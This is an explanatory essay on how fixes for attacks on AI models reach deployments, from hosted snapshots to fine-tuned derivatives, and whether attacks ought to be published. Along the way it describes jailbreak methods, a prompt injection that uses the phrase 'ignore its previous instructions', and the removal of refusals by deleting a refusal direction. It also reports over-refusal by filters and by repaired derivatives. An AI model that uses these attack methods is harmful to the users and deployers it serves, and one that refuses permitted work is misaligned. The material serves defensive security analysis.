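# Late fixes in deployed AI models and the case for publishing attacks

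## How an attack on an AI model is fixed, and why the fix must travel

An attack on an AI model is an input or procedure that makes an AI system do something its developer or deployer meant to prevent. A fix, or patch, is any change that stops a known attack or makes it succeed less often. The upstream developer is the organisation that trained and released the model. The deployer builds the model into a product, such as a bank's customer-service assistant or a translation app, and chooses which version the product runs. These are often different organisations. The upstream developer is usually best placed to repair the model, but a repair doesn't protect a product's users until it reaches that product. Fix propagation is the spread of a fix from whoever made it to the deployments that need it.

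### Weights, hosted models and copies

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, by predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers that determine how an input becomes an output. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the predictions are good, and the final weights are stored in a file. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual size of such a file below 256 gigabytes, small enough to share easily and without a trace. To run the model, a computer also needs software that loads the weights and carries out the arithmetic, called inference code, an inference engine or serving software.

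Many deployers use a hosted model, whose weights stay on the servers of the developer or a cloud company. The deployer's application sends text to the model through an API (a channel by which one program makes requests of another) and gets an answer back. Because every request passes through machines the host controls, the host can inspect requests, block some of them, close an account, or change the model.

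Other deployers hold their own copy of the model. Some download weights that the developer has published and run them on their own server (a self-hosted model). Makers of phones and apps may ship the weights inside the product, so that the model runs on the user's device (an on-device model). In both cases the upstream developer no longer controls the copy. Seger and colleagues stress that publishing weights cannot be undone, because nobody can recall the file or make its holders replace it with a better one. A developer can also lose control unintentionally. Meta at first gave the weights of its language model LLaMA only to researchers it approved case by case, but a week later they had leaked onto the public internet.

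Anyone with a copy of a model can train it further on their own data, which engineers call fine-tuning. The resulting model, called a derivative, has its own weights, so later changes to the original don't affect it.

### Kinds of attack

A jailbreak gets a model to produce output that its developer restricted, such as instructions for building a bomb. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, lists the common methods. For example, attackers ask the model to play a character with no rules, or they translate the request into a language that the safety training hardly covered.

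In a prompt injection attack, an application combines its own instructions with material from elsewhere in one prompt, and the model may act on instructions contained in that material. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's program that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

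People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target (getting past the model's own safety training) and an injection by how it works (overriding the instructions of an application or a user). The difference matters in practice because an injection can break a rule that the upstream developer may not know about, such as a shop's own rule that its support bot must not recommend competitors.

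An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered, sometimes imperceptibly, so that the model misreads it. The standard example is a stop sign altered so that an image classifier takes it for a speed-limit sign. For language models, the equivalent is a string of characters, found by computer search, that switches off refusals. Seger and colleagues describe how strings found by searching on two open models, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA-2, also worked against GPT-4, Bard and Claude. An attack developed on one model can therefore work on many others, and each developer then has to make its own fix.

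Data extraction makes a model reveal text from its training data or from documents that an application has given it. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles by giving a model a single sentence and letting it continue.

Finally, the software around the model can contain ordinary bugs, such as one that shows a customer's data to a stranger or accepts requests without a valid login. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the hosting platform to conventional cybersecurity, but this software is complicated and still young. In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 929 bugs from the public code repositories of five widely used engines. That count covers faults in general and doesn't show how many an attacker could use. According to the summary of the study in *Beyond Microservices* (2026),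 over 35% of the bugs caused wrong output or a hang rather than a crash, so an operator could run a faulty version for some time without noticing.

### Three places for a fix

The quickest fix is usually a provider-side filter, a classifier that the hosting company runs on requests or answers to block the ones it flags. The model itself does not change. When a new jailbreak appears, the host can adjust the filter to recognise it, and the change covers every application whose traffic passes through that filter. The filter works only if it stands between the user and the model. A published model may come with a filter in its inference code, but anyone who runs the code can remove it. Seger and colleagues point out that removing the filter from the image generator Stable Diffusion meant deleting one line.

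A deeper fix is to change the model's weights. The upstream developer trains the model further on examples of the attack, each paired with the desired response, and releases the result as a new version. Anyone with a copy of the weights could in principle do the same, but few will have the examples, staff and computing power.

The third place to make a fix is the serving software. The maintainers of an engine such as vLLM or llama.cpp correct the faulty code and issue a new release. The release doesn't change the weights, so it helps a derivative model as much as the original, provided the derivative's operator installs it.

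| Fix | Who can make it | Who must act when the model is hosted | Who must act when the deployer holds a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-side filter | The hosting company | The host alone | No provider stands in the way of a request; the deployer has to run a filter of its own |
| New weights | The upstream developer | The host, and also the deployer if the application asks for a fixed older version | The deployer; on a device, the maker of the device or app, and often the user |
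| New serving software | The maintainers of the engine | The host alone | The deployer; on a device, the maker of the device or app, and often the user |

Fixes get stuck with the parties in the last column, because each must learn that a fix exists, decide that it is worth the trouble, and install it.

### Partial fixes and complete ones

The quality of the fix also matters. A programmer who finds a bug in serving software can often remove it. Seger and colleagues call such faults discrete bugs, which are self-contained and relatively simple to fix. Changing a model's behaviour rarely fixes a problem so cleanly.

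David C explains why by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a website form and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database engine never interprets what the user typed as a command. A language model has no such boundary between instructions and data, because it receives both as one sequence of tokens and only predicts the next one. David C concludes that developers may never fully stop prompt injection, and harshly criticises filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can endlessly reword them.

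Seger and colleagues add that developers understand the inner workings of these models too poorly to locate a fault with confidence, and that the randomness in a model's output makes it hard to rule out every bad answer. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can target filters too, and that a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards. They say that developers adopt most defences because these seem to work in practice, without proof that they do.

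The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) found that prompt-injection attacks succeeded less often over the course of 2025, but that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be roughly 7%. Real attackers learn from their failures, so this assumption favours the defence. A safeguard that stops 93 attempts in 100 is useful, but some attacks still get through. For most attacks on behaviour, then, the latest fix makes the attack succeed less often and take more effort, whereas a fix for a bug in serving software can remove the vulnerability completely.

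### What publication gives attackers and defenders

Computer security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish the flaws they find. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) developed a general framework for that question. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 for fear of misuse. Both sides had borrowed concepts from software security, and Shevlane and Dafoe wanted to know when such borrowing is sound. They set aside the other benefits of open science and asked only whether a given publication helps people who want to cause harm more than it helps people who want to prevent it.

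Publication helps attackers less if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from one another anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. They do not count the possibility that another research group would soon have published the same thing, and argue that researchers should instead ask which decision the whole field ought to make. Publication also helps attackers less if they cannot use it. This depends a lot on what is published, since a general description takes more skill to use than working code. The people who gain most are those who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves.

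The same two considerations apply to defenders, who may already know about the weakness or may be unable to act on a warning. Three more apply only to defenders: how many additional people will work on a solution after reading the publication, whether an effective solution exists, and how difficult or expensive it is to spread. Shevlane and Dafoe divide this last factor, which matters most for late fixes, into centralisation and adoption. Centralisation concerns whether one party can impose the solution, as a website's owner can by changing its code, or whether many people must each act separately. Adoption concerns how readily each of them will do so. Users will more readily update a program than replace hardware, which is much more expensive.

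Fixes for physical locks hardly spread. Many apartment blocks, offices and hotels use systems in which one master key opens every door. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a method for working out the master key from any single ordinary key. He wrote that no simple and completely effective countermeasure existed short of giving up master keys. Every affected building would have had to change its locks by hand. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he had followed the customs of computer security, where the fix is normally a piece of code.

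Shevlane and Dafoe place software at the other end. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch fully resolves the flaw, and it spreads easily, because downloaded programs often update themselves and a corrected website protects its visitors at once. Attackers are also fairly likely to find software flaws unaided. Shevlane and Dafoe say these points together make a reasonable case for publishing, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch. This waiting period, which security researchers call an embargo, gives the vendor time to write the patch but allows none for it to spread. That is harmless only if patches spread quickly, which the history of Android phones and connected devices puts in doubt.

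"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" is more pessimistic about AI research than about software flaws, and tentatively concludes that publication would do net harm to security in a significant fraction of cases. Its reasons do not carry over directly to attacks on AI models. The paper is concerned with AI used against ordinary social life, as when criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and nobody can patch the habit of trusting a familiar voice. An attack on a model is more like a software flaw, because the model has a maker who can change it. But the paper's case for publishing software flaws rests partly on patches being complete and easy to distribute, and AI models meet these two conditions least dependably. A hosted model behind a provider-side filter behaves much like a website, which its operator can fix for all users at once. A copy of the weights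 on a hospital's server or in a household appliance may be more like a lock, which has to be replaced where it is installed.

How long does a fix take to reach each of these deployments, and how many never get it? If an attack still works on some deployments long after a fix exists, how much does that weaken the case for publishing it?

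## Applications that stay on an old hosted model

An application can keep using an old version of a hosted model for years after the developer has released a better one, because each request names a version and the deployer chooses which. Hosted models should otherwise be the easiest to fix, since the host controls every machine that runs them.

### Snapshots and moving names

Some model names refer to a snapshot, a fixed version of a model that usually has its date in the name. An application that requests gpt-4o-2024-08-06 gets the version of OpenAI's GPT-4o dated 6 August 2024, even if OpenAI has released newer ones. Engineers call this pinning. Other names, called aliases, point to whichever snapshot the host currently assigns to them. For example, OpenAI's alias chat-latest points to the newest model in ChatGPT. In its *Changelog* on 24 November 2026, OpenAI announced another change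 to the model behind this alias and recommended a different model family for applications in production.

Aliases can move to a new snapshot days or weeks after its release. In 2023 OpenAI planned to move the name gpt-3.5-turbo to its 6 November snapshot on 11 December, five weeks later, according to the notice a developer quoted in *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies* (2023). Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of a new release, according to its *Models overview* in September 2025.

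Some aliases also cover only one generation of a model. In May 2026, Google described its aliases as always pointing to the latest stable model. It had just released Gemini 3.5 Flash, but its table still had gemini-2.0-flash pointing to a version from February 2025. An application that used this alias ran on an old model even though it was not pinned to a specific version.

Anthropic has largely dropped aliases. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, its model names have carried no date, so a name such as claude-sonnet-4-6 looks as if it might later point to a newer version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, this is a common misconception. Each name refers to a single snapshot, and any updated version gets a new name. Every application that calls a recent Claude model is therefore pinned to one snapshot, whether or not its developer intended that.

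### Why deployers pin

A new model version can break an application that worked well on the old one. In its API reference (copy hosted by Apidog), OpenAI warns that the same prompt may work differently on two snapshots of the same model, and recommends that developers pin a version and write tests for their application.

The breakage is often hard to see. baeke.info (2026), summarising a migration guide by Microsoft, lists typical changes such as longer and more hedged summaries, fields missing from JSON (a format in which programs exchange data), and tools called in a different order. Nothing crashes and error rates stay flat, so users notice the problem before monitoring detects it.

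In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou measured an early case by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When they tried to run GPT-4's code answers unedited, 52% of the March answers ran but only 10% of the June answers did, largely because the newer version had started to wrap its code in formatting marks. A person would hardly notice the marks, but a program that ran the answers unedited would fail.

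Deployers who pin a model version are being careful, and the same care makes their upgrades slow. Microsoft advises its customers to plan and test a change of model as they would a change of database engine or security library. Few organisations would do that every time someone publishes a new jailbreak.

### From the discovery of an attack to protection

Suppose an insurer uses an assistant pinned to gpt-4o-2024-08-06 to read customers' claims. A researcher finds that a certain hidden instruction in a claim makes the assistant recommend payment, and reports it to OpenAI. The effect on the insurer depends heavily on whether OpenAI responds with new weights or a filter.

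If OpenAI trains the next version to ignore such instructions, the insurer doesn't benefit at first, because its assistant still uses the August 2024 snapshot, whose weights haven't changed. Someone at the insurer has to notice the new version, test it, adjust the prompts and switch over. OpenAI tells customers to run representative requests against both models and compare outputs, speed and cost before moving any live traffic. Unless OpenAI also announces which attack the new version resists, the insurer can't tell this upgrade from any other and has no reason to hurry.

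There may be another company between a model's developer and the people who build applications on it. Make, for example, is a service on which customers build automated workflows, some of which call Claude models. When Anthropic was about to retire Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in June 2026, Make told customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* to go through their workflows and replace the models themselves, because any workflow they left alone would fail. Customers would also have to switch models themselves to get a fix in new weights, but no failing workflow would prompt them to do it.

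A provider-side filter needs none of this. OpenAI could adjust a classifier on its own servers and make the insurer's assistant safer the same day, without anyone at the insurer knowing. This works only if OpenAI also applies the filter to the old snapshot.

The hosts' documents give less detail about this than a deployer would want, though Anthropic's are the clearest. Anthropic guarantees that the weights behind a model name never change, but says that the systems around them, including safety classifiers, can. It can therefore put a new filter in front of an old model, but it doesn't promise to do so for every attack or every model.

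Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models and others through its Azure cloud, says that a model's weights are fixed once it is generally available, and that security patches to the running software do not affect outputs. Such patches can fix a bug in that software, but a filter that blocks a jailbreak has to affect outputs, so this assurance doesn't cover it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* defined "legacy" models as those that no longer receive updates, and Anthropic uses the word in the same sense. Neither definition specifies whether "updates" includes filters. I think it mostly means weights and features, but an insurer deciding whether to stay on an old snapshot would have to ask.

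### The repair of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic publicly used a filter to repair a hosted model, Claude Fable 5. It had released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which went only to selected cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code that showed how to exploit one.

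Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of what followed. On 12 June, after learning of Amazon's report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that, by its own measurement, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

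Applications didn't have to change anything to get this fix. Anthropic gives new weights a new name, and this model kept its old one, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* described the result as a new version of Fable 5. On 3 December, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* still listed claude-fable-5 as active, with retirement no sooner than June 2027. If an application called that name in early June and again in July, the new classifier applied to the second call.

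Most of the 19 days went to building the classifier and satisfying the government, since distribution on Anthropic's own platform took about a day. Distribution to other companies' clouds took longer. Anthropic promised to restore access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible" but gave no date. Because the model was suspended there too, customers went without it during the wait but were not exposed.

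The repair is a weaker precedent for old snapshots for two reasons. The 99% figure covers only one technique, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. The classifier also protects only one model. Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, although its own tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic accepted this because the technique had reached only routine defensive work that weaker models could do anyway. But to stop an attack that worked on a whole family of models, Anthropic would need a filter on each one and would have to decide how far back to go.

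Anthropic admits that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure. The filters were already strict. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests run before the suspension, reports that testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had also complained about the strict filters.

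A host can reduce such errors later. On 7 August Anthropic loosened a different Fable 5 filter, which had blocked almost every biology question at launch. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), several weeks of rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Pinned applications receive these changes automatically, just as they receive the protection. From July, a deployer who had pinned Fable 5 to keep its behaviour stable would have seen some debugging requests go to a weaker model, with no new version to test beforehand.

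### When hosts retire old snapshots

If no filter covers the old snapshot, the insurer stays exposed until it migrates or the host shuts the snapshot down. As of 18 November 2026, OpenAI planned to shut down gpt-4o-2024-08-06 on 14 January 2027, about 29 months after the date in its name. Some snapshots have lasted longer. OpenAI shut down gpt-4-0314, from March 2023, after three years, and scheduled gpt-4-0613 to shut down in October 2026, after 40 months.

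Among the other large hosts, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft publish their own rules alongside their lists of models. Amazon publishes the rules for Bedrock, its service for hosted models, in AWS's *Model lifecycle* and, for older models, *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. The table gives the rules as they stood between May and December 2026.

| Host | Notice before shutdown | How long a version stays | An application that does nothing |
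|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | No fixed term; 29 to 40 months in the cases above | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Current models: at least a year from release | Requests fail |
| Google Cloud | Google sets the date once the next stable version is out | No fixed term; about 16 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash | Requests fail |
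| Microsoft Azure | At least 60 days | 18 months from launch | Standard deployments move to the replacement unless the deployer has opted out; reserved capacity does not |
| AWS Bedrock | 6 months or 45 days for models launched since 7 September 2026 | At least 12 months for earlier models | Requests fail |

How long an application stays exposed can depend on the host as much as on the model. Azure retired gpt-4o-2024-08-06 on its Standard service on 31 March 2026 and moved customers to GPT-5.1, more than nine months before OpenAI's own retirement date. If OpenAI had trained a fix into the GPT-4o snapshot of 20 November 2024, an application pinned to the August snapshot could have gone without it for about 16 months on Azure and almost 26 months at OpenAI.

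Azure lets deployers choose whether their application is upgraded when Microsoft sets a new default version, only when the old version expires, or never. If they choose never, the application stops working when the old version is retired. The first setting gets fixes to deployers who pay no attention to updates, but the upgrade can also break their applications, which is why others stay on an old version.

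OpenAI can shorten its notice periods when safety or compliance concerns require it, and Microsoft reserves the right to an emergency retirement for security problems. It is hard to know when either company would use this power. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice of GPT-4o's shutdown instead of the six months it promises, and did not explain why.

Applications can stay on an old hosted model past its planned retirement date. Google first planned to retire Gemini 2.5 Flash Image on 2 October 2026 but later postponed this to 15 March 2027, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. OpenAI may let customers buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, and Bedrock customers can make private arrangements with the model's maker. Bedrock also offers paid extended access to some earlier models. Barking Iguana, a developer's blog,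 gives the price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. The customers who pay for this find it hardest to migrate, and their applications do not appear in the public retirement tables.

Developers can know a model's shutdown date and still be unsure which model names it covers. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer with gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 in production asked whether OpenAI was shutting down only the dated snapshot or the general name gpt-5-mini as well. By November, OpenAI's schedule listed both.

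Hosts have their own reason to keep retiring models. Anthropic says in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* that the cost and complexity of serving models grows roughly in proportion to their number. Retirement limits how long applications can stay on an old hosted model, but no one imposes such a limit on downloaded copies. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of past models and hopes to make some of them available again one day. A revived model would still have its old weaknesses, so its safety would depend on the filters Anthropic put in front of it.

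### Do newer versions resist attacks better?

Forcing the insurer to migrate protects it only if the replacement is harder to attack. In a 2023 study, Chen, Zaharia and James Zou put 100 sensitive questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, first plainly and then inside a role-playing jailbreak called AIM. Under the jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June. GPT-3.5 answered 100% in March and 96% in June, and the share of plain questions it answered rose from 2% to 8%.

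Results from 2025 are also mixed. Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak (one that works across a whole class of harmful requests) for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025). They still found such jailbreaks in every system they tested. In a public contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Andy Zou, Maxwell Lin, Eliot Jones and colleagues, 2025), people made 1.8 million prompt-injection attempts against 22 AI agents, and over 60,000 succeeded. An agent's resistance had little to do with its model's size or capability. Newer models are usually more capable, so this is some evidence against assuming that an upgrade brings protection, though the contest did not compare successive snapshots of one model.

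Filters may explain much of the biological result, since developers have concentrated them on that kind of misuse. The repair of Fable 5 shows that a filter can do a lot without new weights. Comparing an old and a new model as customers receive them therefore combines the effects of better weights and better filters, and the host could have added those filters to the old model too.

The insurer needs to know whether this particular hidden instruction still works on the replacement model. In its schedule, OpenAI recommends gpt-6-luna to users of GPT-4o but gives no figures on how well either model resists attacks, so the insurer would have to run the attack against both. It can't do that if the researcher and OpenAI keep the details private.

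## Fine-tuned copies that do not receive the original's fixes

Suppose the insurer replaces its hosted model with an open model that it fine-tunes on several thousand old claims. Later, the open model's developer trains the original to ignore hidden instructions in documents, but the insurer's copy still follows them.

### How a copy separates from its original

Fine-tuning starts from a complete copy of the original model's weights, θ, and changes them by Δ, so the fine-tuned copy has weights θ + Δ. When the developer later repairs the original, it releases θ + F, where F is the fix. The fine-tuned copy still has weights θ + Δ, without F.

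Ordinary software is easier to fix. A program usually keeps someone else's library as a separate part, so its maintainer can install a repaired release without changing the rest. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, contrast this with reusing a model, which creates a new model that inherits the old one's weights and behaviour. The new model still contains the original, but nobody can replace it separately.

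The insurer can get the fix in two ways. It can download the repaired original and repeat its own fine-tuning, if it still has the training data and someone who knows how the fine-tuning was done. Or it can merge the change by subtracting the old original's weights from the repaired original's weights to get F, then adding F to the weights of its own copy. Merging takes little compute and needs no training data, but the developer worked out F for the original, and F may interfere with what the insurer's training changed.

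How hard a derivative is to repair also depends on how it was made. Some makers leave the original unchanged and train a small add-on, called an adapter, which the software loads together with it. The most common kind is LoRA, which stores the changes in compact form. An operator could load the adapter on top of the repaired original, though it might work less well there because it was trained with the old weights. A quantised copy is compressed by storing each weight with fewer bits, and its maker only has to compress the repaired original in the same way. A merged model combines the weights of two or more models, and its maker has to redo the merge when one of them gets a fix.

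### The family tree on Hugging Face

On 25 June 2025, Chen and colleagues collected the descriptions of every public model on Hugging Face, the most widely used site for sharing models. Of the 1.82 million models, 0.54 million were described as derived from another model. Fine-tuning produced 79% of these derivatives, quantisation 19% and merging 2%.

The tree has 25,184 families of very uneven size. Four-fifths contain five models or fewer, while the ten largest together contain 173,593 models, almost a third of all those with a known relative. The largest, with 32,554 members, descends from Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small language model by the Chinese company Alibaba.

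Chains of descent average six models, and the longest runs to 40 steps. In a long chain, a fix may have to pass from one maker to the next, and it stops at the first who does nothing. The average makes most of the tree look deeper than it is because a merged model has several parents and so adds many chains at once. This is also how merging can dominate almost half of all chains while accounting for 2% of derivatives.

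Derivatives accounted for only about 15% of downloads, and models that others had built on accounted for 82%. The two groups overlap somewhat because a model can be both. Most people who download a model therefore take an original. But downloads are a poor measure of how many people an attack could reach, because one company can download a derivative once and serve it to thousands of customers.

Chen and colleagues also took a snapshot of the site every week for 17 weeks, from March to July 2025. They counted a model as updated if its maker changed more than the documentation after the first upload and described the change with a word such as "update", "checkpoint" or "fix". Only 8% of models qualified. Their counts imply that about 28% of the models others had built on were updated, against about 7% of derivatives. This is what we would expect if originals improve and copies stay as they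 are, but the evidence is indirect. The counts include updates unrelated to safety and do not measure whether a derivative's update brought in a fix from its original.

Hugging Face lets the owner of a model point to a newer version in the model's description. Only 1,899 owners, or 0.1%, had done so. The insurer would almost certainly not be able to find out whether anyone had repaired its original from the page where it downloaded the model.

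### Inherited weaknesses and new ones

A fine-tuned copy starts with every weakness the original had when it was copied. Tan, Yu and Sakuma (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that jailbreaks developed against a pretrained model tend to also work on models fine-tuned from it. Publishing an attack on a popular model may therefore expose thousands of fine-tuned copies as well, while the developer's fix repairs only the original.

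Compressing or merging models can also preserve weaknesses. In four groups of models that Chen and colleagues tested, copies compressed to 8 or 4 bits mostly had about the same rates of successful jailbreaks and prompt injections as the original. In eight groups of merged models, the merged model usually resembled either the safest or the least safe of its parents, so merging a repaired model with an unrepaired one may keep or lose the repair.

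Fine-tuning can also damage a model's existing safety training. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) summarised early experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, was enough to make both models answer most harmful requests. Fine-tuning on popular, harmless datasets also weakened their safety training, though less.

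Newer measurements of ordinary fine-tuning are more mixed. Chen and colleagues compared 75 frequently downloaded derivatives with their originals. In the 19 cases where the maker had retrained all the weights on labelled examples, the success rate of prompt injections rose by 16 to 36 percentage points, with a median of 22. Jailbreaks showed no consistent trend, as the median success rate fell by 3 points but at least one derivative's rate rose by 36. In the 16 cases where the maker had trained only a small part of the model, such as an adapter, the typical change was close to zero. The groups are small and contain different originals, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

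Fine-tuning on harmful examples severely damages a model's safety. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B on such examples, sometimes mixed with ordinary tasks such as summarising conversations. Afterwards the models gave safe answers to between 1% and 20% of harmful test questions, and mixing in the ordinary tasks hardly helped.

Even if the insurer repeats its fine-tuning on the repaired original model, the new training could undo part of the repair.

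### One repair attached to many derivatives

Retraining every fine-tuned copy is impractical, so several groups have tried to make a single repair that works for a whole family of models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) does this without any training, and its method builds on earlier research into how models refuse requests.

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers adds to a long list of numbers, the model's internal state. Earlier researchers had found that the tendency to refuse corresponds roughly to one direction in this state, so moving the state along that direction makes the model more likely to refuse. Han and Takahashi measure the direction in the original model, where the safety training is intact, and strengthen it in the derivatives.

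1. They run the original on prompts from nine harmful and five harmless test collections, and record its state in every layer just before it begins to answer.
2. In each layer they average the states for the harmful prompts, subtract the average for the harmless ones, and scale the difference to length one. Call the result v.
3. For each weight matrix W that writes into that layer's state, they calculate the update λv(vᵀW) and store it in a small file.
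4. They add the stored update to the matching matrices in any derivative of the same original.

The term vᵀW measures how much of the matrix's output lies along v, and the update adds that part again, scaled by λ. The main version sets λ to 0.2 for small models, which amplifies the refusal direction by a fifth and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. Measuring the direction took one or two minutes on a single GPU. The deployer can load the file with standard adapter tools and remove it if something goes wrong.

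Setting λ to −1 makes the formula delete the direction, and attackers already use this method to remove refusals from open models. Anyone who obtains the repair could reverse it this way, so Han and Takahashi plan to release the directions in stages after a review for misuse.

Han and Takahashi tested the method on 14 models with one to two billion weights, from two families, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. They ran each model on 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts in total, using about 60% of the prompts to find the directions and the rest for scoring. They grouped the results into four scores from 0 to 100, and higher is better on all four.

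| | Resists harmful requests | Refuses help with cyberattacks | Accepts harmless requests | General knowledge and reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama original | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 | 40.2 |
| Eight Llama derivatives | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| The same, repaired | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 38.4 |
| Qwen original | 64.0 | 62.3 | 46.4 | 31.2 | 51.0 |
| Four Qwen derivatives | 64.7 | 60.1 | 26.3 | 22.0 | 43.3 |
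| The same, repaired | 68.2 | 69.0 | 24.4 | 22.6 | 46.1 |

On Llama, the derivatives averaged 4.2 points below the original, and the repair recovered 2.3 of those points, or about 55%. That percentage combines measures that the repair affected differently. The derivatives' biggest loss was in general ability, which the repair didn't restore and, because it targeted refusals, couldn't be expected to. Most of the recovery came from resistance to harmful requests, where the repaired derivatives scored above the original. The 4.2-point gap is also somewhat inflated because Han and Takahashi count the raw Llama model, from before Meta's safety training, as one of the eight derivatives. That model scored 15.5 points below the original, and without it the average gap would be about 2.6 points.

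The results for Qwen are weaker. Its derivatives averaged 7.7 points below their original, and the repair recovered 36% of that gap. The derivatives had lost almost no resistance to harmful requests but refused far too many harmless ones, and a repair that encourages refusal can only increase those refusals. Another version of the method raised the Qwen score on cyberattacks by 26.8 points but left the derivatives accepting fewer than 5% of the harmless test requests.

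Larger models gained less. On four derivatives of the eight-billion-weight Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose by 0.6 points. On four derivatives of Qwen3.5-27B, it fell by 0.4 because the models became more cautious with harmless requests and slightly worse at general tasks. Three of the eight small Llama derivatives also got worse on average. Han and Takahashi reversed the loss for one of these by using everyday instructions as the harmless prompts in step 1, so better design may reduce the side effects.

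These scores are rough. Three AI models judged each answer, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of the answers. With a single judge, the gain in resisting harmful requests could have become a loss, so Han and Takahashi trust the direction of the changes more than their size. They did not test attackers who adapt their prompts to the repaired model, as someone working from a published attack surely would. On the Llama models, an earlier method called RESTA achieved the same average gain of 2.3 points and made the models slightly more willing to accept harmless requests. The case for the new method therefore rests partly on how easy it is to attach and remove.

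### Prefixes and simulated damage

In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) imagine a vendor that fixes a model without changing its weights. The vendor sends its customers a prefix of 50 learned vectors, which the software places in front of every prompt. The vectors take the place of words but don't correspond to any. The vendor first trains the prefix so that the model imitates a safer model's answers, then trains it further so that the model prefers those answers to its own unsafe ones.

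The prefix adds about 200,000 numbers to Llama-2-7B, or 0.003% of the model's size. It cut a standard measure of toxic language by 69%. A LoRA adapter with 200 times as many numbers cut it by 73% but slowed the model by 24%, compared with 2.5% for the prefix. Arif and colleagues also tested attacks that adapt to the model, and the patched models resisted them about as well as the safer models they had learned from.

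Arif and colleagues trained a separate prefix for each model they repaired, so a vendor would need to repeat the work for every derivative or show that one prefix works for all of them. Prefixes also don't combine well. One trained against toxic language reduced the rate of toxic output on a difficult test from 100% to 43%, but averaging it with another trained against gender bias brought the rate back to 100%. Training one prefix on both problems in turn gave 58%. A vendor fixing a new problem every month would have to keep retraining the combined prefix and checking that the old fixes still held.

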